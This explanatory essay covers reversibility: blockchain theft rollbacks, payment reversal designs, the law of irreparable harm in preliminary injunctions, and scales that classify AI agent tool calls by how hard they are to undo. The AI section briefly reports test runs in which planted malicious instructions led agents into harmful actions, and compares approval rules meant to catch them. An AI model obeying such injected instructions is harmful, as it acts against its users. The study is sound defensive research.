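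Ethereum's developers did not try to reverse the largest cryptocurrency theft. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of another exchange, publicly asked Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin to roll the chain back. Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's core developers, explained that this was impractical because Bybit's staff had approved the transfer themselves, after the hackers altered what their screens displayed, so it followed Ethereum's rules. He also explained that no lock held the ether in place, as one had in 2016, and the hackers were moving it within hours, much of it to other blockchains.

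A targeted change like the one in 2016 would therefore have recovered little. Rolling back the whole chain would have erased every other transaction since the theft, on a network that handled more than a million a day. Many of those were one side of an exchange for dollars, goods or coins elsewhere, and the rollback would not have undone the other side. Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to keep paying its customers, so the company bore the loss.

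Flow, a smaller blockchain, came close to a full rollback. On 27 December 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw to create counterfeit tokens and took about $3.9 million. Validators stopped the network, and the Flow Foundation proposed restarting it from a point before the attack, which would have deleted about six hours of everyone's transactions.

Alex Smirnov, a co-founder of deBridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains, objected that nobody had consulted his company and that the rollback could do more damage than the theft. If one user had moved $10,000 from Flow to Ethereum during those six hours and another had moved $10,000 the other way, the rollback would leave the first with the money on both chains and the second with it on neither. Somebody, probably the bridge, would have to make up the difference. The foundation dropped the plan within two days. The network kept its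 history, restricted the accounts that had received counterfeit tokens, and began destroying those tokens.

Flow's first plan would have restored the earlier state almost perfectly, but only within Flow's own records, and it would have hurt people who had nothing to do with the theft. The plan Flow adopted is a selective undo that leaves unrelated transactions alone, as the forks at Ethereum and Sui did. It works only while the stolen money is still within reach, and on a fast network that may be a matter of minutes.

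### The price of protection

In his paper, Nakamoto objected that because banks can reverse payments, merchants have to be wary of their customers and ask them for more information than they would otherwise need. Reversals also raise prices. Suppose a shop sells headphones for $100 that cost it $95. If a customer reverses the payment and keeps the headphones, the shop loses $95, which is the profit from 19 other sales. If this happens with 1% of sales, the shop has to charge about $101 to make the same profit, so honest customers each pay about a dollar more.

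Paying an extra dollar for chargeback protection on a $100 purchase may be worthwhile. If 2% of sellers would take the money and send nothing when payments are irreversible, a customer would lose $2 on average. The extra dollar buys very little when customers already trust the seller. The right length of a reversal window therefore depends on who is more likely to cheat and how long buyers need to notice. A long window also makes the money less useful to an honest recipient, who may need it to pay someone else, as the London banks found in 1974.

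Stablecoins are digital tokens that companies promise to redeem for ordinary money. By default, stablecoin payments have neither chargebacks nor the US legal protections for debit cards, as Chargeflow notes. The larger issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address, but they mostly do so for police and courts, so a buyer whose goods never arrive can't expect an issuer to freeze the seller's tokens.

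In 2022, Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford University proposed tokens with a reversal window of a few days. A victim would ask a panel of judges to freeze the disputed tokens, and the judges would later decide who should have them. If the thief had already passed the tokens on, the freeze could follow them to later holders. This makes it harder to profit from theft, but a shop could accept a payment in good faith and find it frozen the next day. Recipients might reasonably discount such tokens until the window closes.

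Researchers at Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, published a different design in 2025. The buyer's money goes into a holding account, and an agreed arbiter can only release it to the seller or return it to the buyer. The seller can't spend the money in the meantime, so a refund doesn't require undoing any later payments. If the arbiter agrees, the seller can pay a fee to get the money early.

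## Irreparable harm: how courts decide what money cannot undo

A refund can undo a payment, but money cannot adequately compensate for many other losses. A court has to decide which losses these are when someone asks it to stop an action before it has ruled on whether the action is lawful.

Suppose a wholesaler's former sales manager is about to publish its confidential supplier prices. The wholesaler sues, but the trial may be two years away. An *injunction* is a court order to do or not do something, and anyone who disobeys it risks a fine or even prison. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* explains that a *preliminary injunction* usually comes early in a case and preserves the existing situation while the case continues.

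An order made before trial may restrain someone who has done nothing wrong, because the judge has not yet heard all the evidence. Courts therefore ask whether the claimant could safely wait. They have less reason to intervene early if a judgment after the trial could put things right. Harm that such a judgment couldn't put right is called *irreparable*.

Money is only one of the remedies available after a trial. In *Roland Machinery v. Dresser Industries* (1984), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, distinguished "no adequate remedy at law" from "irreparable harm". It held that a claimant has no adequate remedy at law if damages would not be enough, but suffers irreparable harm only if waiting until after the trial for any remedy would also leave a lasting loss. If a neighbour's new shed stands a foot over the boundary, money may be a poor substitute for the land, but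 a court can order him to move the shed after the trial.

### The American and English tests

The current federal test for preliminary injunctions comes from a dispute over naval sonar, which environmental groups said was injuring whales and dolphins off California. Chief Justice Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, wrote that claimants must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

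The lower courts had allowed claimants with a strong case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Roberts called this too lenient for an extraordinary remedy. But requiring harm to be likely can exclude the claim with the larger expected loss. A 10% chance of destroying a $50 million wetland is an expected loss of $5 million, while an 80% chance of destroying a $1 million orchard is an expected loss of $800,000. Only the orchard's owner could show that harm is likely. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred a sliding scale, under which a claimant who is very likely to win can get an injunction even if harm is less likely. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how much of the sliding scale they may still use.

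Justice Thomas (2006) held in *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L. L. C.* that a winning claimant who wants a permanent injunction must show that they have suffered an irreparable injury, that damages and similar remedies are inadequate, that the balance of hardships justifies an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. A jury had found that eBay infringed MercExchange's patent on a type of online market. The trial court refused an injunction, largely because MercExchange was willing to license the patent and didn't use it commercially. The appeals court reversed, applying a general rule that patent owners who win get injunctions. Thomas rejected both approaches. A patent owner who prefers licensing an invention to manufacturing it, such as a university researcher, might still suffer a loss that damages can't repair.

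The justices agreed on the test but not on how often patent owners would pass it. Roberts was not surprised that courts had usually granted injunctions, because money rarely protects a right to exclude others. Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed to firms that use patents mainly to collect licence fees. If such a firm's invention is a small part of a product, the threat of an injunction may let the firm demand far more than the invention is worth, and damages may well be enough.

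English courts decide whether to grant an injunction before trial using the test Lord Diplock set out in *American Cyanamid Co v Ethicon Ltd* (1975). In that case, a company with a patent on absorbable surgical stitches wanted to keep a rival's version off the market until trial. Once a claimant has raised a serious question, the court asks whether damages would adequately compensate the claimant and whether the defendant could pay them. If so, it should normally refuse the injunction, however strong the claim looks. If not, it asks whether the claimant could adequately compensate the defendant if the injunction turned out to be wrong.

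The House of Lords granted the injunction. The rival had not begun selling its stitches, so the injunction would close no factory. But if surgeons grew used to the stitches, the patent owner might find it commercially impossible to insist on their withdrawal after winning. A court could still have ordered them withdrawn, but that would not have restored the market as it was.

### From lost customers to missed church services

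Kraft had sold cheese in grocery stores under the name "Cracker Barrel" for decades when the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel Old Country Store began selling food to grocers under the same name. Judge Richard Posner (2013), writing for the Seventh Circuit, upheld a preliminary injunction against the chain. Shoppers who disliked its ham might blame Kraft and stop buying the cheese, and it would be very hard to work out afterwards how many sales Kraft had lost because of the confusion.

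A claimant must do more than assert that its reputation or market is at risk. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked a federal court in California to stop Anthropic from using their song lyrics to train its AI models. Anthropic had already agreed to maintain safeguards against its model Claude reproducing lyrics, so the request covered only training. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused the request because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm to their reputation or to the market for licensing lyrics. Whether AI companies needed licences for training was still an open legal question. The ruling did not decide whether the training was lawful, and the publishers could still seek damages if they won later.

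Courts often treat the disclosure of a secret as irreparable because no order can make people forget it. If someone uses a secret without revealing it, money may be enough. In *Faiveley Transport v. Wabtec* (2009), a Swedish maker of train brakes accused a former licensee of using its secrets to make brakes for the New York subway. The federal appeals court in New York overturned a preliminary injunction because the licensee was keeping the secrets to itself, and damages could cover the lost profits. By this reasoning, the wholesaler has a much stronger case for an injunction if its former manager plans to publish the supplier prices than if he plans only to use them in his next job.

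Environmental damage is an easier case in principle. The Supreme Court said in *Amoco Production Co. v. Gambell* (1987) that money can seldom repair it adequately and that it is often permanent. Yet the Court refused to halt oil exploration off Alaska, because the exploration was unlikely to cause such damage. In *Winter*, the appeals court calculated from the Navy's figures that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and disturb their behaviour 170,000 times. The Navy replied that nobody had documented a sonar injury in those waters in 40 years. Roberts did not decide who was right, because he thought the Navy's need to train its crews outweighed any such harm. Courts therefore require irreparable harm for a preliminary injunction, but can refuse one even when that harm is shown.

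Judges sometimes treat the violation of a constitutional right as irreparable in itself. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Supreme Court blocked limits of 10 or 25 people at religious services in parts of New York with high rates of Covid-19. It relied on an earlier ruling that losing First Amendment freedoms, even briefly, is an irreparable injury. The Court acknowledged that some people could watch services on television but said this was not the same as attending. A later service isn't quite a replacement either, for much the same reason that Sunstein thinks an engineered river cannot replace a wild one.

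### Money that nobody can collect

A purely financial loss is usually reparable, but it can become irreparable if nobody will be able to pay. In 1985 Hospital Products, a struggling maker of surgical staplers, ended its contract with its American distributor. The distributor held between $10 million and nearly $30 million worth of the staplers, which might now be hard to sell. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), Judge Posner explained that an injunction was justified mainly because Hospital Products was insolvent, and ordinary creditors seldom recover much from a bankrupt company.

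Posner distinguished a defendant's inability to pay from a loss that is hard to measure. A court that has to guess at the loss is as likely to award too much as too little, so the claimant faces a risk but not necessarily a loss on average. If the defendant can't pay, the claimant will receive too little however accurately the court calculates the damages.

The defendant may also be legally immune from paying damages. In *Odebrecht Construction v. Florida Department of Transportation* (2013), a builder challenged a state law that barred it from public contracts because a related company did business in Cuba. Florida could afford to pay damages, but its immunity from suit meant the builder couldn't recover the profits from contracts it was wrongly prevented from winning. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that this made the harm irreparable.

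The test therefore concerns the remedies available as well as the kind of loss. If the wholesaler's agent wrongly pays a supplier $18,000, the harm is reparable if the supplier is solvent but may be irreparable if it is about to fail. Even then, an American federal court generally can't freeze a defendant's assets before trial just to make sure it can pay an ordinary debt, as the Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999). English courts can do so if they see a real risk that the defendant will put the assets out of reach.

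### Harm to the government

When a government loses in a lower court, it may ask a higher court for a *stay*, which suspends the order while it appeals. To get it, the government has to show that the order would do it irreparable harm. The US Supreme Court has decided many such requests since President Trump's second term began in 2025.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, ended grants that no longer matched the administration's priorities, and a trial judge ordered it to reinstate them. The administration put the cost at $783 million, a figure the researchers disputed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants*. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court let NIH withhold the money. They reasoned that lost money is not usually irreparable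 harm but becomes so when the payer can't get it back. The researchers had not promised to repay the grants if they lost the case, and had said they couldn't continue their projects without the money.

The researchers' lack of funds thus counted against them. It made the government's loss irreparable, but it also meant that losing the grants might end their research for good. In a brief posted by the legal group Protect Democracy (2025), the challengers argued that harm to public health outweighed the risk that the government might not recover everything. The order doesn't address that harm and rests largely on the separate ground that the case probably belonged in another court, so it is hard to tell how much the point about repayment mattered.

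The researchers had also persuaded the trial judge to set aside NIH's internal guidance on what to fund. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, would not suspend that part of the judgment. The government had said little about the guidance in its application, which suggested to her that losing it caused the government no irreparable harm.

The idea that any order blocking a government's policy harms it irreparably goes back to a 1977 opinion, according to Yaradi's *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"* (2026). The Supreme Court expanded the idea in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). Yaradi counts 25 emergency decisions about the Trump administration's actions in 2025, of which the government lost five, and thinks the Court now almost assumes such harm. The success rate alone is weak evidence for this, because the government chooses which cases to take to the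 Court and the justices also consider who is likely to win.

The most detailed recent argument about irreparable harm is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. California* (2026). The President had ordered officials to compile lists of adult citizens for each state, prioritize prosecuting people who issue ballots to ineligible voters, and propose new rules for postal ballots. A judge barred the officials from carrying out these instructions in the states that had sued. On 24 August 2026, the Court suspended the judge's order. The majority thought the states had probably sued too early, before the instructions had harmed them. It found irreparable harm to the government because the judge had interfered with the executive branch's internal workings, and because an appeal would come too late for the November elections.

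Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the government had contradicted itself. It said that it might never carry out the President's instructions when it argued that the states weren't harmed, but that it needed to carry them out immediately when it argued that it was harmed itself. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that an injunction can harm the President only if it stops him from doing something lawful, and the government hadn't argued that the instructions were lawful. The majority replied that a court that acts without jurisdiction can do irreparable harm even if the government would eventually lose.

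The election deadline is the stronger of the majority's two reasons, because no later judgment could let officials use the lists in an election that was already over. The other reason, interference with the executive, applies whenever a court blocks a federal policy. If such interference is always irreparable, the question of irreparable harm no longer helps distinguish one of these cases from another.

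The Supreme Court does not automatically find that blocking the government causes irreparable harm. In December 2025 it refused a stay in a dispute with immigration judges because the government had not shown such harm at that stage. SCOTUSblog found this notable because the Court had for years seemed to be moving towards finding irreparable harm almost automatically. In March 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington also rejected the idea that an injunction harms the government "any time" a court issues one, and added that the government had not named one concrete harm from leaving things as they were (D.C. Circuit, 2026). When the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve that June, the majority relied on the weakness of the government's legal case, while Justice Jackson would have relied on the lack of irreparable harm, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports.

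### When the injunction does the damage

An injunction can itself do irreparable harm. In *Winter*, the trial judge had required the Navy to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Navy already did so at 200 yards, so the order made the shutdown area 121 times as large. Officers said one interruption could waste several days of training. The appeals court had suggested that the Navy could return to court if it became unable to train its crews, but the Supreme Court thought that might be too late.

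US federal courts usually require a claimant to post an *injunction bond*, a guarantee that pays the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. In England, the claimant normally promises the court to pay those losses. The distributor in the stapler case posted a $5 million bond. Hospital Products would still have had to prove its losses, and could not have collected more than the bond. Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction, and Posner accepted that payment on the bond might come too late to save the company.

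He reasoned that a judge who must act before knowing the truth should minimise the expected cost of a mistake. Let *P* be the probability that the claimant will win at trial, *H*ₚ the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge refuses the injunction, and *H*_d the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The judge should grant the injunction only if

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d.

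Suppose a landlord is about to demolish a cold store that a dairy rents, and the dairy has a 40% chance of proving that its lease forbids this. The demolition would cost the dairy $300,000, and a delay would cost the landlord $150,000. The table applies the formula to three situations.

| Situation | Expected cost of wrongly refusing | Expected cost of wrongly granting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
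| Neither side could recover its loss | 0.4 × $300,000 = $120,000 | 0.6 × $150,000 = $90,000 | Grant |
| The landlord could pay $250,000 in damages | 0.4 × $50,000 = $20,000 | 0.6 × $150,000 = $90,000 | Refuse |
| The landlord could pay nothing, but the dairy posts a $100,000 bond | 0.4 × $300,000 = $120,000 | 0.6 × $50,000 = $30,000 | Grant |

The rows differ only in the possibility of repayment, which can change the result. In the first row, the formula favours the dairy even though the dairy will probably lose at trial. If neither side could recover anything, the dairy would need only a one-in-three chance of winning at trial for the formula to favour it. *Winter* requires claimants to be likely to win, so under its wording the dairy might well get no injunction.

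Posner presented the formula as a summary of the usual test and conceded that judges usually can't put numbers on the harms. Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting, accused the majority of rewriting the law of preliminary injunctions. The formula is probably most useful as a reminder that a small chance of a large irreparable loss to either side can outweigh a large chance of a small one.

Refusing or suspending an injunction can also make a later ruling pointless. In August 2026 Roberts let above-ground construction of a new White House ballroom continue while the Supreme Court considered a judge's order to stop it. The legal scholar Steve Vladeck (2026) argued in *245. Irreparable Harm, "Administrative" Stays, and the White House Ballroom* that there was no defensible explanation for Roberts's decision. Roberts gave no reasons, so nobody outside the Court can tell how he weighed the harm of delay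 against the difficulty of removing a building.

### Does the rule decide cases?

In *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1990), the law professor Douglas Laycock argued that the rule almost never determines whether a claimant who has won at trial gets an injunction. After reading more than 1,400 cases, he concluded that courts treat damages as adequate only if the claimant can use the money to replace exactly what they lost. Few claimants want an injunction when they can do that, as with ordinary wheat. Money can't replace land, health, a vote or a reputation in this way, so almost anyone who prefers an injunction can show that damages are inadequate.

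Laycock thought that courts refused injunctions for other reasons, such as excessive hardship to the defendant or a threat to free speech, and cited the irreparable harm rule as a justification. He wanted them to give the real reasons. He made an exception for preliminary injunctions, where the judge doesn't yet know who is right and the need to show irreparable harm is a real obstacle.

*Walgreen Company v. Sara Creek Property Company* (Posner, 1992) shows how little the rule may require. Walgreen ran a pharmacy in a Milwaukee shopping mall, and its lease barred the landlord from renting space to a competitor. When the landlord tried to do so, Walgreen stood to lose only profits, which the landlord argued experts could estimate. The court still upheld a permanent injunction, because estimating years of lost profits would be expensive and unreliable.

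Gene Shreve answered Laycock in *The Premature Burial of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1992), and rulings after the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay* later provided evidence against Laycock. Christopher Seaman (2016) studied contested requests for permanent injunctions in patent cases from that decision through the end of 2013. Courts granted about 84% of the requests when the patent owner competed with the infringer, but only about 21% when it didn't. Since both groups had proved infringement, the difference suggests that judges were asking whether money would be enough.

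Laycock's supporters could reply that judges were really worried about the leverage Kennedy described, which is a reason based on hardship. The figures can't show which explanation is right. Mark Gergen, John Golden and Henry Smith (2012) argued instead that the Supreme Court had accidentally changed the law in *eBay* while claiming to restate tradition. Samuel Bray (2016) defended the requirement that damages be inadequate. He argued that judges have to supervise injunctions and punish people who disobey them, so it makes sense to reserve injunctions for cases that need them.

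Laycock seems to have been largely right about the law he studied, but less so about patent law after 2006. His criticism also never fully applied to deciding what a claimant can safely leave until after trial.

### People outside the case

Under the wording of the *Winter* test, courts look first at harm to the claimant. The whales were not claimants, so the Court considered injuries to them as losses to the people who study, photograph and watch them. Courts can consider harm to anyone else only as part of the public interest.

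Posner counts harm to outsiders on whichever side it supports. Suppose the dairy's landlord wants to replace the cold store with a clinic, and a delay would cost patients $60,000 in travel and lost wages. With no damages or bond available, the expected cost of wrongly granting the injunction rises from $90,000 to 0.6 × $210,000 = $126,000. That is more than the $120,000 expected cost of wrongly refusing it, so the judge should now refuse.

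The formula counts only 60% of the patients' loss because it measures the harm from mistakes, and an injunction is a mistake only if the landlord turns out to be right. Yet the patients would have to travel during the delay whichever side won. One could defend the discount by arguing that, if the dairy is right, nobody was entitled to a clinic on that site before the lease ended, but that is a judgement about the patients' rights, which they have had no chance to argue. An injunction bond wouldn't help them either, since it normally protects only the parties the court restrained.

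## Reversibility scales for AI actions and automated decisions

A judge can spend weeks deciding whether one action would do irreparable harm, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour, so the company that runs it needs a rule it can apply in advance. Researchers and governments have drawn up scales that could provide one. Each scale gives an action or decision a single label, which helps determine how much the AI may do alone. A single label is convenient, but it has to cover whether the earlier state can be restored, whether the consequences can be undone, what reversal would cost and who can carry it out. An action is often easy to reverse in one of these respects and hard in another.

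### Five classes for an agent's tools

Waghmare and Sufi sort each use of a tool into one of five classes and suggest a permission for each.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested permission |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Act, then notify |
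| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable substitute at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Information has gone out, data is gone for good, or nobody can recall or make good some other consequence | Never act without explicit authorisation |

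The *principal* is the party whose existing authority and recovery tools are assumed when assigning the label. Suppose the wholesaler's spreadsheet software keeps old versions of the price list. Overwriting the list is R1 if the agent can restore an old version, but R3 if only the manager can, because the agent then needs another person's help.

When a call has several effects, the most serious one sets the class. A tool's basic class reflects the broadest thing it can do, and narrower uses get a lower class only if a rule describes them exactly. For example, a tool that edits files may have a preview option that changes nothing. A database command that starts with SELECT doesn't automatically qualify for a lower class, because it can call functions that change data. Any unrecognised tool gets R4.

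A company can lower some calls to class R1 by first saving a copy of a private file. If the copying fails, the original class applies again. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

R3 also covers every change to access rights, passwords, the availability of a service or physical objects, however easy it is to undo. Letting a colleague read an empty folder is therefore in the same class as a change that takes a month to repair. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class mixes two ideas. An operator may have good reason to want approval for every change to access rights, but the label then doesn't show how hard the change is to reverse.

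### Comparing the labels with the tools' own hints

Waghmare and Sufi used the classes to label 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. With AI assistance, they put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. They counted each tool once, however rarely anyone uses it, so this doesn't mean that agents often do irreversible things. Anthropic looked at uses instead, and estimated that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible.

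Many tools come with hints from their makers that mark them as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", meaning that they deal with things outside a closed system. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other open-world tools became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and non-destructive ones became R1.

Comparable hints were available for 481 tools. The two labels agreed for 363 and differed for 118. Where they differed, the hint gave the higher class in 85 cases and the lower one in 33. Some of these differences were inevitable because no combination of hints produces R2. The hints can mark a tool as destructive, but they can't show that someone could remedy the damage for a known price.

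For 61 tools, the hints and the list differ on whether an agent must ask before acting. Under the hints, an agent could freely use 20 tools that require approval under the list, but would need approval for 41 that the list leaves open. Ten tools that the list places in R4 carried read-only hints. These figures do not show that the tools' makers made errors, because the list's labels are only drafts.

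### What the reviewer disagreed about

Sufi rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft labels on 75 of them. His review shows where the scale is hardest to apply.

| Draft class | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The two sets of labels mostly agree on tools that do nothing and tools whose effects are permanent, but disagree on nearly everything in between. The review left almost no tools in R1. Of the 31 that had that label, it moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4.

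Some of the disagreement was about whether to count effects on other people. Suppose an agent renames a shared document and the software automatically emails everyone who uses the document. The draft labels are based only on whether the agent can change the name back, so a reviewer who also counts incidental notices like these emails will choose a higher class. The labels also depended on who was supposed to carry out the recovery and whether to allow for possible failures. All of these disagreements can arise even when everyone understands correctly how a tool works.

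The 51% match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows the correct labels. The reviewer was one of the two people behind the project, and for 139 of the tools he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Some proposals were mistaken, including an R0 for a browser search tool that can also write its results to a file. An earlier plan to have three people rate the tools independently did not go ahead.

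The sample also understates agreement across the whole list, because it included every tool in the small R1 and R2 classes. If each class counted in proportion to its size, the match rate would be about 74%, though that isn't a measure of accuracy either. For 38 of the 148 ratings, the disagreement would change whether an agent has to ask first. In 36 of those cases, only the reviewer's class requires asking.

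Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks on whether their software applies its rules as written, and it passed all of them. Since the expected answers came from the same rules, this shows only that the software is consistent.

### Closing a browser tab

Even a simple action may have no single correct reversibility class. Suppose an agent closes a browser tab where someone was writing a complaint to a hotel. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether drafts like this come back, using five kinds of editor in three browsers. The agent or its user could reopen the page from its address or use the browser's command to restore a closed tab.

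| Editor | Open the address again (all three browsers) | Restore the tab in Chromium or Firefox | Restore the tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Nothing | Full draft | Nothing |
| Text box that saves for the current session | Nothing | Full draft | Nothing |
| Text box that saves every change on the computer | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box that saved only the first edit | First edit | Full draft | First edit |
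| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The researchers also restarted Chromium and Firefox. The text box that saved every change recovered the full draft if the browser used the same user profile. With a fresh profile, none of the text boxes recovered any text.

The table doesn't prove that Safari is worse at recovering drafts, because the researchers operated Safari through its normal desktop windows and the other two browsers through automation tools, and their settings also differed. An empty box shows only that these recovery methods failed, and an expert might still find the text on the disk.

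The draft list puts closing a browser in R3, but the reviewer put it in R4. If the page saves every change, R1 may be correct, at least for the text. A cautious operator could use the highest class for every tab, but the agent would then have to ask before closing any page, even one that only shows a weather forecast. The alternative is to find out which editor and browser are involved, which requires more information than the tool's name.

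### Whether the classes improve on a simpler rule

An operator could instead make the agent ask before any call that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi compared the two approaches using 2,158 recorded runs of agents on test tasks. In 949 of these runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read.

The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their five-class system would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, and the simpler two-class rule before 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the five-class system would not have interrupted users less often, with 1,904 requests for approval compared with 1,895 under the two-class rule.

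All 11 additional catches came from how the system treats visits to web pages. Once an agent has read data, the system treats any call that could send information out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes web page requests, because the address can reveal information. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the system caught 18 actions, the same as the simpler rule, so the distinctions between R1, R2 and R3 contributed nothing to its advantage. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody knows whether users would have refused the actions when asked.

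### Four classes and a ratio

*Revisable by Design* divides actions into four kinds: idempotent (I), which change nothing in the outside world; reversible (R); compensable (K); and irreversible (X). Actions that would be prohibitively expensive to compensate for are also labeled X.

"Idempotent" is a poor name for actions that leave the world unchanged, which is how the paper describes them in words. In mathematics, an idempotent action has the same result whether one does it once or twice, and the paper's formula expresses this meaning. Deleting a file fits the formula, because deleting it again changes nothing more, but it is not harmless. The description in words is therefore the better definition.

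The paper also defines a *reversibility ratio* for a task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = (number of available tools in classes I and R) / (number of available tools).

If the wholesaler's agent has a tool for editing files (R), one for sending email (K) and one for making payments (X), its ratio is 1/3. Adding seven tools that only read information raises the ratio to 8/10, although the agent can still make the same mistakes as before.

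The paper infers that, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* of *n* actions will have costs that nobody can avoid if the user's new instructions conflict with them. With a ratio of 0.8, that is at least 20 actions in every 100. This holds only if the agent uses its email and payment tools at least as often, on average, as the others. An agent that only reads files takes no such actions, whatever its ratio. The ratio describes the tools available to an agent and is of limited use for predicting how a particular agent will use them.

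### The email and the payment

The two scales give different results for the wholesaler's morning.

| Action | *Revisable by Design* | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the price list, which the agent can restore | Reversible | R1 |
| Emailing the list to 1,200 customers | Compensable | R4 |
| Paying the supplier $18,000 | Irreversible once settled | Probably R3 |

The two scales agree about the file if we consider it before the email is sent, but they rank the other two actions in opposite orders. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi always classify deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, whatever the sender does next. The payment fits R3 because getting the money back depends on the supplier or a bank. It could be R2 if the supplier had agreed in advance to return mistaken payments for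 a small fee.

The scales conflict because they use different tests. *Revisable by Design* is about whether an agent can still satisfy its user after the user changes the instructions, and a correction may be enough for that. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether information has escaped, which no correction can change.

The choice of scale could affect which actions the agent takes without approval. If the manager allowed her agent to take any compensable action without asking, it would send the email before she saw it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's suggested permissions, the agent would need approval for both the email and the payment. Neither label indicates which mistake would cost more. If the emailed prices are $2 too low and the wholesaler honours 3,000 orders at those prices, it loses $6,000. The payment costs the wholesaler very little if the supplier refunds it promptly, but $18,000 if the supplier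 goes bankrupt.

### Canada's impact levels

Governments have used similar labels for decisions about people. Canada's federal departments must assess any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a benefit, and give it an impact level from I to IV. In the version in force in early 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* described the levels like this:

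| Level | Size of the impact | Typical reversibility and duration |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

The system could decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person had to make the final decision at the two higher ones.

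In the descriptions, large impacts are lasting and small ones are brief, which is often but not always true. Suppose a system wrongly refuses someone a visitor visa, and an official corrects the mistake a week later. The refusal was brief and easy to reverse, but if the applicant wanted to attend a funeral that week, they missed it.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed including reversibility and duration in the definition of each impact level, along with the risks from the data and the setting. The current guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), lists the same factors. It says that impact levels "also vary" with reversibility and duration, whereas an older edition presented these two as the criteria that distinguish the levels.

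In practice, a questionnaire determines the level. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. Reversibility is covered in a group of 20 questions about impact, worth up to 52 points. A system with the maximum score on these 20 questions and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II, while a system with no points for impact and the maximum elsewhere would score 69%, which is Level III.

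Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme, since a system with severe effects will usually score points for other reasons. Still, the level can't be read as a measure of reversibility. A department can also reduce a system's score by 15% by doing well enough on separate questions about consultation and safeguards. A system at 52% would then fall to about 44%, and from Level III to Level II, even if its decisions were no easier to reverse.

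The guidance tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question they are unsure about, so not knowing whether a decision can be reversed lowers the score. Waghmare and Sufi do the opposite by putting unrecognised tools in R4. Their default seems safer, although it leads to more requests for approval.

### Article 7 of the EU AI Act

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lists eleven criteria that the European Commission must consider when it assesses whether a use of AI is risky enough for the high-risk list. One of them is how easily the outcome can be reversed. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. For other outcomes, the Commission must consider the technical solutions available to correct or reverse them.

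Suppose a recruitment system rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, and the employer notices and invites her to an interview the same afternoon. The correction was quick and cheap, but the rejection still counts as not easily reversible because it affected her right not to be discriminated against.

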